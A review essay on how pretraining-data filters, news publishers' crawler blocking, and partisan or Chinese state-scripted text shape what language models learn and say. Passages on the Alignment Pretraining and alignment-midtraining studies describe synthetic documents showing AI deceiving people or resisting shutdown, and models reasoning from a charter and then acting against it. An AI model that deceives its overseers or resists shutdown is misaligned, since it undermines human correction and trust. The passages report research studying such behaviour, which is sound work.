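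Lucy and colleagues studied whose web pages get filtered out. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, which they used to identify each site's topic and country and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then took another page from each site and ran it through six quality filters and four language filters, which remove pages that don't seem to be in English. If only the top-scoring tenth of pages were kept, a filter that ignored topic would keep about 10 percent of the pages on each topic. At that cutoff, the filter built on Reddit-linked pages kept 32 percent of pages from news and media sites, more than for any other topic. It also kept 43 percent of game developers' pages and 32 percent of correspondents'.

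When set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth instead, the same filter discarded 31 percent of home inspectors' pages and about a quarter of estate agents'. A filter built on Wikipedia favoured pages by laureates, sopranos and composers, and removed those by wedding planners and dental assistants at about twice the average rate. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower with all five filters that compare pages with reference texts. Wealth and status don't explain all the differences. Individuals' pages did better than organisations', partly because many organisations' pages only list products. One of the language filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, in part because East Asian pages often mix languages.

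### What filtering does to a topic's share

A filter can shrink a topic without singling it out, because what matters is how its pass rate compares with the average. Let q be the share of the corpus that a topic has before filtering and r its pass rate, the fraction of its text that the filter keeps. Its share afterwards is

q′ = q·r / Σ q·r

where the sum runs over all topics and equals the overall pass rate. A topic gains share if its own pass rate is above the overall one and loses share if it is below.

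Wettig and colleagues provide real numbers for this. They sorted the pages in their 200-billion-token corpus into 24 topics, such as politics and health, and separately into 24 formats, such as news articles and tutorials. A large Llama model labelled a sample, and small classifiers learned to label the rest. The researchers then measured the mixture that each filter left. Since each filter kept 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, the overall pass rate was 15 percent, and the pass rate for each format follows from its shares:

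| Format | Share before filtering | Share after FineWeb-Edu (pass rate) | Share after DCLM (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% (11%) | 3.9% (7%) |
| Press releases and other organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% (11%) | 0.6% (3%) |
| Essays, editorials, profiles and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% (31%) | 11.0% (25%) |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% (63%) | 6.9% (29%) |
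| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% (11%) | 26.0% (17%) |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% (8%) | 12.4% (22%) |

For news articles under FineWeb-Edu, the formula gives 0.090 × 0.112 / 0.15, or 0.067. The corpus held two and a half times as much news as encyclopedia-style text before filtering, and less than half as much afterwards.

Both newer filters cut the share of news, whereas the older filter built on Reddit links ranked news sites highest. The comparison is loose, because Lucy and colleagues classified whole websites by how their owners describe them, while Wettig and colleagues classified single pages. But the reference texts could explain the difference, since Reddit links led largely to news sites and people seldom ask GPT-4 to write a news report.

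Journalism as a whole did not shrink. Wettig and colleagues count editorials, profiles and long reads as nonfiction writing, which roughly doubled under FineWeb-Edu. DCLM's filter raised the share of text about politics from 7.9 to 12.4 percent of the corpus. News articles on all subjects made up 3.9 percent of that filtered corpus, so at least two-thirds of its political text must have come from other formats, such as essays, blogs and comments. Training on it would expose a model to more political text than training on the unfiltered web, with less of it straight reporting.

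Most developers combine filtered web pages with other sources, and give each source a weight w, its share of the mixture. A topic's share of the mixture is then the sum of w·q′ over the sources. Suppose a developer takes 85 percent of its text from web pages filtered with FineWeb-Edu, 5 percent from books that contain no news, and 10 percent from the licensed archive of one newspaper. News makes up 0.85 × 0.067 + 0.10 × 1, or 15.7 percent of the mixture. That is more than in the unfiltered web, but nearly two-thirds of it comes from that one newspaper. It is therefore hard to tell from the total amount of news whose news judgement a model learns from.

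### Tuning the mixture to tests

Developers choose filters and weights largely by how well the resulting models do on standard tests. Wettig and colleagues showed how much the choice of test matters. They trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures of the 24 topics and another 512 on mixtures of the formats, then used the results to predict which mixture would do best on each of two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday activity.

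The best mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag had little in common. For MMLU, the share of science and technology rose from 4 to 26 percent, and sport and fitness almost disappeared. For HellaSwag, sport and fitness rose from 7 to 12 percent, home and hobbies from 6 to 17 percent, and tutorials from 4 to 20 percent. The share of news articles fell from 9 percent to 4.5 percent for MMLU, 7 percent for HellaSwag, and 3.1 percent in the mixture tuned to both tests. Neither test measures knowledge of recent events, so the procedure reduced news without anyone deciding that news was unimportant.

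FineWeb-Edu's success also depends heavily on its mixture of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters, which averaged 51.6 percent on nine tests when trained on the cleaned corpus and 54.2 percent when trained on pages that FineWeb-Edu had selected. They then copied only FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, and picked pages at random within each combination. These models averaged 53.8 percent, so the mixture alone produced 84 percent of the filter's gain. On MMLU it produced 73 percent. For DCLM's filter, the mixture produced only 35 percent of the gain on average, which suggests that this filter depends more on choosing particular pages within each topic and format.

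The 84 percent is a rough figure because it is the ratio of two small differences, 2.2 points and 2.6 points, in tests of small models. Copying the topics alone kept 29 percent of the gain and copying the formats alone kept 33 percent. These add up to 62 percent, well short of 84, so chance may have played some part. The result still shows that selecting text by a score for educational value can improve a model mostly by changing what the corpus is about.

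### Do filters only remove noise?

Filters may change the mix of topics only as a side effect of removing junk, which is more common in some topics than in others. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this view. The researchers trained models of 350 million parameters on text selected with several sets of reference texts. Stricter selection generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But for most of the reference sets, very strict selection made the models worse at predicting the reference texts.

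Under the scoring formula, a page can score well by being unlike the rest of the crawl, which explains this result. If the filters worked by finding more text like the references, the opposite should have happened. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text on a large scale.

Another of their experiments is evidence against treating the scores as a measure of noise. Training on clean text can make a model better even at predicting noisy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. The researchers mostly saw this effect when they added noise themselves by scrambling the order of the tokens in some documents. When they ranked text with a quality filter instead, training on higher-scoring text gave no consistent advantage in predicting lower-scoring text. They think this kind of filtering mainly aligns the training text with the tests that developers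 use.

The proportions in Wettig and colleagues' corpus also make the noise explanation hard to accept in full. Spam and advertising pages made up only 2.2 percent of the cleaned corpus, but the filters discarded 85 percent of the corpus, and spam was still 1.4 percent of what DCLM's filter kept. Other formats surely contain noise too, such as blogs full of errors. But sport and fitness fell from 7.3 percent of the corpus to 1.5 percent under FineWeb-Edu, and match reports aren't noise, though they teach little that a school would put on its syllabus.

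### English standards for other languages

Filters built for English now affect which text is chosen in many other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate about five million web pages from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, then trained a small classifier to predict those scores from the original pages, so that it could rate new pages without translating them. They kept the top tenth of pages in each language. Models trained on these pages did about as well on standard tests as models trained with the best existing multilingual filter.

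Sabolčec and colleagues also checked for cultural bias, using questions about regional and cultural knowledge. On CulturalBench, one such set of questions, a model of 8 billion parameters scored 61.6 percent with their FineWeb-Edu version and 61.4 percent with the existing filter. When they trained the classifier on English pages alone, the score fell to 59.3 percent. They conclude that adapting the filter introduces no bias, provided the English original has none.

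Both filters in the comparison select pages by a learned standard of quality, so similar scores can't show that the standard is culturally neutral. The test also measures what a model knows about a country, not what it would emphasise. The study does show that the English standard carries over well to other languages. Even for languages outside its training data, the classifier's scores mostly agreed with those of language models given a prompt like FineWeb-Edu's. A standard that began as one English prompt can therefore help decide which Basque or Japanese pages count as worth learning from.

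### What publishers withhold

Filters can only select from pages that a crawler collected. At a paywall, a crawler typically gets only the headline and opening sentences, so it collects what an editor put first and misses the qualifications further down. Wettig and colleagues grouped such fragments with other incomplete pages in a category that made up 0.9 percent of their corpus before filtering and 0.2 percent after DCLM's filter.

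Publishers can also turn crawlers away through robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. News sites do this far more than others. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on November 25, 2026. Of the 6,368 whose file it could read, 16.8 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 17.8 percent blocked Common Crawl's. The marketing software firm BuzzStream found that 79 percent of 100 leading US and UK news sites blocked at least one training crawler, according to Search Engine Journal.

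Most of this blocking is recent. *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits* summarises a study which found that the largest news sites in major training corpora restricted 3 percent of their text in April 2023 and 45 percent a year later. More publishers now block AI crawlers by default, except those they approve. Reuters and Time did so by June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*), and the Wall Street Journal did by November (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*).

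Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones. Zhu (2026) studied 9,611 news and media publishers in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*. Among those with high ratings for factual accuracy, 47 percent restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8 percent of those with low ratings. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a wider gap: 60 percent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites.

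Blocking also varies with political leaning. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) reports that 58 percent of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, but only 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones did. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, found a similar pattern among 8,082 news domains at the end of 2025. The rating service Media Bias/Fact Check places 52 percent of these outlets at the centre or moderately to the left, but they made up 75 to 92 percent of those that blocked, depending on the AI company. Outlets far from the centre on either side rarely blocked. Zhou and colleagues counted blocks on the crawlers that fetch pages for search and live answers, so their figures are only indirect evidence about training text.

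Not every outlet fits the pattern. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* lists seven of the top 50 news sites as allowing all eleven crawlers it checked, including Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report, but also the Independent and Politico. The difference affects the make-up of a corpus whatever the publishers' motives, but politics may not be the reason for it. In the sample of Zhou and colleagues, blocking was also concentrated among newspapers and highly rated outlets, which have more original reporting to protect.

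The share formula gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose that outlets rated high and low for accuracy start with equal amounts of text, and that every outlet Zhu counted as blocking any AI crawler blocks a given developer's crawler. The pass rate is then 0.53 for highly rated outlets and 0.92 for low-rated ones, and the highly rated outlets' share of the text falls from 50 to 37 percent. The real effect on any one developer would be smaller, because few outlets block every crawler. A filter like GPT-3's would not correct the change, because it gave reliable and unreliable news about the same scores.

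Countries differ as well. Thunderbit, a software company, counted blocking by 88 percent of German news sites and 80 percent of French ones in its 2026 survey, but by no Russian ones. Its samples for each country may be small, but there were large differences earlier too. At the end of 2023, 79 percent of leading news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20 percent in Mexico and Poland, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*

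A publisher's articles can still reach training data after it blocks crawlers. Older collections keep copies made before the block, so the loss falls mainly on recent news, and other sites quote and rewrite blocked articles. Obeying robots.txt is also voluntary. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* reports that some publishers allege in lawsuits that AI companies took their text despite a block or from behind a paywall. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that in autumn 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a single standard instruction for refusing AI training, but on different timetables and with nothing to enforce it.

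Many publishers refuse training but still allow search, which can send them readers. Zhu found that highly rated outlets blocked a company's training crawler 18 percentage points more often than its search crawler. An assistant may therefore quote a newspaper's report from this morning even though it was pretrained on little of that paper's recent work.

Developers can pay to license some of the missing text. OpenAI, for example, has a deal with the Associated Press, whose reports appear in many other outlets. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* quotes a warning that a gap was already opening between companies that can license data and everyone else. Researchers who study open corpora mostly can't license it, so their figures may understate how much professional news the leading commercial models learn from.

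## How slant in training documents passes into answers

Many documents that pass through filters favour one side of an issue, and a model could learn those positions along with the facts. Most studies of this question measure stance, meaning support for or opposition to something, such as tighter limits on immigration. Stance is different from salience, which is how often a topic comes up. A model can oppose such limits when asked but otherwise rarely mention immigration, or it can bring immigration up constantly without favouring either side. Evidence that a model's positions come from its training text therefore doesn't show that its emphasis does too.

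### Political lean in corpora and in models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political lean of six datasets with the answers of the models trained on them. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data is public and doesn't overlap. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset, and two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both non-political text and political text with no clear lean.

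| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
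| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, but the two highest left-to-right ratios come from post-training data. In the pretraining corpora, the ratio is between 1.66 and 2.55, and at least about 94 percent of the documents are neutral.

The labels contain a fair number of errors. On about 2,900 news articles that people had rated for slant, the classifier found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. Its left-leaning labels were correct 83 percent of the time and its right-leaning labels 80 percent. Because it missed more left-leaning text, mostly by labelling it neutral, the true ratios may be higher than the table shows.

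False alarms could matter more than misses, because neutral documents are so common. The classifier assigned a lean to 14 percent of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, since it assigned a lean to only 6 percent of all documents in Dolma 3. But if it mislabelled even 2 percent of neutral pages, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of the documents it counted as political. Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on 145 documents from OLMo's corpus, where it did better, but none of these were neutral, so the test could not measure false alarms.

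They also checked which news sites the documents came from. Of the documents from the 94 popular US news sites they had ratings for, 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning sites. But 74 of the 94 sites, or 79 percent, are left-leaning by the same ratings. Much of the skew may therefore reflect which outlets exist and attract readers, rather than anything corpus builders did.

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of training datasets and models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare, and law and order. They used a language model to label documents as supporting or opposing each policy, then calculated a dataset's stance as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59. Free-market economic policy was supported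 by 397 documents and opposed by 1,153, which gives −0.49. To measure the models' stances, the researchers asked whether they agreed or disagreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement in 72 wordings and sampled 30 answers to each. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a dataset's stances and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88.

Eight issues are too few for a precise estimate. For a correlation r across n issues, ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.45 when n is eight. Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 therefore has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relationship, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. One extreme issue could also produce a high correlation, as in the Chapel Hill study,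 which had only five issues. Ceron and colleagues tested for this by leaving out one issue at a time, and the results were fairly stable except for Pythia's.

A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora hardly differ from one another. Their stances on the eight issues correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Falcon 2 must therefore match Pythia's corpus almost as closely as its own, so the correlation can't show that each model follows the text it learned from. Anything that pushes writers and models in the same direction would produce the same result. For example, people and models may both respond more favourably to "expanded" welfare than to "restrictive" finance because of the wording. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause.

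*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) also compared models with their corpora, using issues from US Supreme Court cases. Ceron and colleagues report that it found a strong correlation with the training data but no significant correlation with post-training data. Their own study found correlations of 0.93 and above with post-training data. However, OLMo's stances already correlated with its pretraining corpora at 0.91 or more, so its high correlations after post-training don't show that the post-training data added much.

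### Further training on partisan text

Researchers can test for a cause by changing the training text. In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three were collections of news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning), and three came from Reddit forums (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). The researchers first filtered out text that seemed hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

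They then gave each copy the Political Compass test, which uses 62 statements to produce an economic score and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). The copies generally moved towards the politics of the added text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after news, while its economic score changed by 0.61 after Reddit and 0.90 after news. Training RoBERTa on more partisan text, and for longer, did not push it to the extremes.

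Since the copies of the model started out identical, the added text must have caused the differences between them. But left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differ in the stories they choose, the facts they report and the tone they use, and the experiment didn't separate these. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit had more effect on social scores, and news on economic ones, because forums argue more about social issues while news often covers the economy. The measure is also rough. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". They acknowledge that critics have found the questionnaire vague and its scoring unclear.

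Their tests of hate-speech detection are more relevant to editorial judgement, because the model doesn't have to give an opinion on politics. The researchers trained each RoBERTa copy to flag hateful posts using the same examples. The copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.8 for the copy trained on right-leaning news. On hate speech against men, the first copy scored 85.6 and the second 86.9. The gaps are only about a point each, but they suggest that partisan text can slightly change which posts a model flags as hateful.

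In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) kept the topic fixed and varied the outlet. They adapted each copy of BERT to one week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio (NPR), an average of about 384 articles. They turned questions from Pew Research Center surveys in spring 2020 into sentences with a blank. In one sentence, about closing most businesses, the blank could be filled with "necessary" or "unnecessary". They scored each answer by dividing its probability in the adapted copy by its probability in the original BERT, and compared these scores with the survey answers of people who named that outlet as their main source of news.

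The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without any added news. In a second test, which used economic news and surveys of consumer confidence, the correlation was only 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the national economy had been doing and −0.27 for questions about people's own past circumstances. The negative result makes some sense, because people know whether their income fell without following the news.

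The correlation of 0.46 pools all the outlets and questions, so a copy could do fairly well by picking up from any outlet that most people took the virus seriously. It therefore doesn't show how well the copies captured differences between the outlets' audiences. There is some evidence of a difference, though. The copy trained on Fox News gave more weight than the CNN copy to the answer that the virus was a "minor" threat, and the most similar sentences in Fox's coverage were more often reassuring. Whether a threat is major or minor is a judgement of importance, so this result is closer to salience than the answers about closing businesses are, although the survey had already raised the subject.

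Chu and colleagues caution that they didn't measure causality. This matters most for the audiences, who chose their own outlets. The researchers chose the news added to each copy of BERT, so that news did cause the change in scores. Both the facts each outlet reported and its tone or framing could have contributed.

### Changing the corpus from the start

Further training may have small effects because the model has already learned from a lot of other text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying what the corpus contained about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most documents about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total and included news articles, research papers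 and science fiction in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers want. Some scenarios had matching documents among the invented ones, and the rest did not. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

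| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent. The documents about bad behaviour therefore didn't give the model a clear preference for misaligned actions, and they had no effect on the other scenarios. The documents about good behaviour had a large effect on both sets of scenarios.

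The two sets of invented documents cover the same scenarios in almost equal numbers, so neither the topic nor the amount of text can explain the gap between 51 and 9 percent. But the sets differ in what the AI does, not only in how the writer describes it, and they also give reasons why the AI rejected the alternative. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the AI's conduct from the effect of those reasons. These documents can also shape answers more directly than most training text, such as a story about unemployment, because a model that has learned how AI assistants behave, and is then told that it is one, has an obvious pattern to follow.

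Much of the effect lasted through post-training, which was identical for all the models. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad behaviour was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the slant of the documents did not predict the direction of the final result. Each version was trained only once, so small differences, such as 45 versus 51 percent, could be due to chance.

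Timing mattered as well as quantity. Good-behaviour documents spread throughout pretraining led to a misalignment rate of 13.2 percent after post-training. Adding less than a tenth as much of this text just after the rest of pretraining led to a rate of 15.2 percent. If news works the same way, a news archive that a developer adds near the end of pretraining could influence the model more than its share of the corpus suggests.

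The method of post-training can also affect how much such documents shape the answers. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), models trained on documents about a charter of principles followed the charter more than a control model did, by 34 percent after training on example answers but only 8 percent after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it produces. Some models quoted the charter in their written reasoning and then gave answers that went against it, so they still had the information, but it had little effect on their decisions.

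The Norwegian culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors, so researchers in Norway tested how copyrighted works, including newspapers and books, affect language models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained one model of 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words that excluded these works and another on 82 billion that included them, using the same number of training steps. The second model scored 6.73 percent higher on average across 28 tasks, including summarising, translation and answering questions.

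The researchers then continued training the first model on different kinds of copyrighted text. Newspapers alone raised its average score by 6.37 percent and nonfiction books by 3.22 percent, while fiction lowered it by 1.40 percent. Each of the resulting models had 10,000 more training steps than the original, so extra training could explain some of the change from the original, but not the gap between newspapers and fiction. When the researchers started instead from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English, adding the copyrighted works made very little difference.

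The Norwegian results measure skill, not stance or emphasis. A model could learn from newspapers how to write a good summary without adopting their editors' view of which events deserve one. The results do show that developers can have a reason unrelated to editorial judgement for including news. In the English mixtures of Wettig and colleagues, by contrast, tuning to standard tests reduced the share of news.

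### The same events told differently

The ideal experiment would keep the facts fixed and vary only how writers present them. Recent experiments come close, but they use kinds of text other than news.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained copies of ten models on short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events stayed the same, but each copy's replies expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The researchers then gave the copies a questionnaire, written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation. Parts of it covered several kinds of thinking that the training had not, such as how people explain events. On these parts, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 17 percent to between 31 and 41 percent.

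In the part of the questionnaire about attention and memory, meaning what a person notices and recalls about a situation, the trained belief gained 8 to 21 percentage points. This is one of the few results in this research that concerns emphasis rather than opinion, although the copies chose from ready-made replies instead of writing their own. Copies trained on replies expressing worthlessness also stated their own needs less often, a measure close to a mention rate.

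Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in different formats. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained belief gained 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. The smaller gains are probably a better guide to the effect of training on news, because news mostly reports what other people did and said, and because training on replies resembles post-training more than pretraining on articles.

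In an experiment reported on Anthropic's alignment science blog, researchers trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that gave different reasons for liking the same cheeses. One set linked the preferences to affordability, and the other linked them to American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items, and the second followed the values in its documents. This fits Entman's idea of a frame, since the same preferences acquired a different meaning. But the documents stated the values outright, whereas a news story usually only implies them.

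De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the wording. They took 191,817 factual claims and had a model restate each one in five ways, for instance by appealing to authority or using emotional language, without adding facts. For the claim "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas", one version said this was "widely acknowledged" and another called him a "blues legend". They then trained models to judge whether claims were true, but weakened the correction for mistakes about false claims in one of the framings, to make a model easier to fool with that kind of wording. They didn't test whether a model picks up these framings from text.

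De Lima and colleagues left out moral and political frames because these usually require extra content. Any experiment that keeps the facts fixed faces the same difficulty, because a writer can rarely frame a subject in Entman's sense without saying something new. Such an experiment can still vary the order, the headline and the space given to each fact, but most newspapers do more than that. A study of government-scripted news, covered in the next section, uses matched control texts instead.

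### Testing for emphasis

A questionnaire about policies can't show which policies a model would bring up, because the questions supply the topics. In the documents Ceron and colleagues studied, left-leaning and right-leaning texts shared many topics, but the left-leaning ones contained more about affordable housing, renewable energy and the rights of minorities, and the right-leaning ones more about taxes, gun laws and Christianity. A model trained on more of the left-leaning text might mention housing more often even if its position on housing stayed the same. They measured these topics in the documents but not in the models' answers.

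With a small change, Feng and colleagues' design could test this. A researcher could ask each copy an open question, such as what the country's main problems are, and count how often it mentions housing or gun laws. The Norwegian models would also be useful, since some were trained on newspapers and others on novels, but the researchers have not released the ones trained on copyrighted works. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so someone could ask them about the future of technology and see whether the one trained on stories of misbehaving AI mentions the dangers of AI more often.

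## State control of news and its effect on models

In most countries, many newsrooms decide separately what to emphasise, which makes it hard to trace one institution's editorial line into a model. China is easier to study because the central government supplies finished articles and orders newspapers to print them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced these articles into a training corpus and then looked for their influence on American models' answers. Five of their six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 countries.

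### How to recognise a scripted article

Some of the same researchers had developed a way to identify government-written articles, described in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025). They searched about 11 million articles from 2012 to 2022 for nearly identical text that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers. Newspapers also share weather reports and soccer stories by choice, but these rarely appear in so many papers on the same day. The researchers checked their results against more than 1,000 leaked government directives, according to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

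Scripting affects which stories newspapers make prominent as well as how they word them. The scripted share of front-page articles in Communist Party newspapers rose from 6.7 percent in 2012 to 20.3 percent in 2021. In the first weeks of January 2020, before the Wuhan lockdown, 708 newspapers together printed fewer than 50 articles a day about COVID-19, nearly all of them scripted. A corpus made from those papers would contain little about the early outbreak except the government's version. Not every script praises the government, though, and SCCEI mentions one from 2012 that was a factual report on heavy rain.

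Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 scripted articles with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. They call all of this text state-coordinated media.

### State text in training data

The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million Chinese documents. They counted every run of five consecutive words in each document. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that run i appears in two documents, the similarity of the documents is

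Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

which is 0 if they share no runs and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. They set the bar this low because crawled pages also contain advertisements and other articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

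By this test, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated media. The rate ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and was about the same as the overall rate among documents about soccer or the weather.

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 8 percent of all the Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site and a site for reading fiction. The list of 3,383 news sites was probably incomplete, but Waight and colleagues think the share is low mainly because official phrases spread across the Chinese internet. Many matched pages also mixed unrelated items, only some of which contained state text.

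Removing every known government and news site from a corpus would therefore leave most of the matched documents in place. The low figure also means that a match is not necessarily a state news article. A page with one official paragraph can count as much as a full reprint, so the 1.64 percent is the share of documents that contain such text, not the share of all text that comes from the state.

The share of documents that match state text is about 41 times the share that come from Chinese Wikipedia's website. This comparison is uneven because it includes copies of state text on any site but includes Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text with the same method, the ratio fell to about 12. Many developers also add Wikipedia to their training mixtures separately, so neither ratio would hold for every model.

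OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models could complete phrases from state-coordinated media. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of this text and 1,000 distinctive of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and counted the phrase as memorised if the completion was close to the real ending. Five models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

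The state phrases should have been harder than the other phrases for a model to guess without having seen them. In a sample of CulturaX, just 6 percent of their openings had a single continuation, compared with 44 percent for the other phrases. The models also reproduced some three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles. This is good evidence that the models had trained on state-coordinated text, though it can't show whether the text changed their answers.

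### Training a model on scripted news

To test for such a change, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained three copies on 64,000 passages each. The first copy trained on scripted news, and the second on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third trained on general web pages of similar length, excluding any that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

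The researchers saved each copy after every 6,400 passages and gave all the saved versions the same short post-training in English so that they could answer questions. They then asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama, which had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick each model's answer about half the time.

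After 6,400 scripted passages, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news and general web pages also made the answers more favourable, but had less effect. The final versions answered one of the questions as follows:

| Added text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
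| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that fully reflects the people's will |

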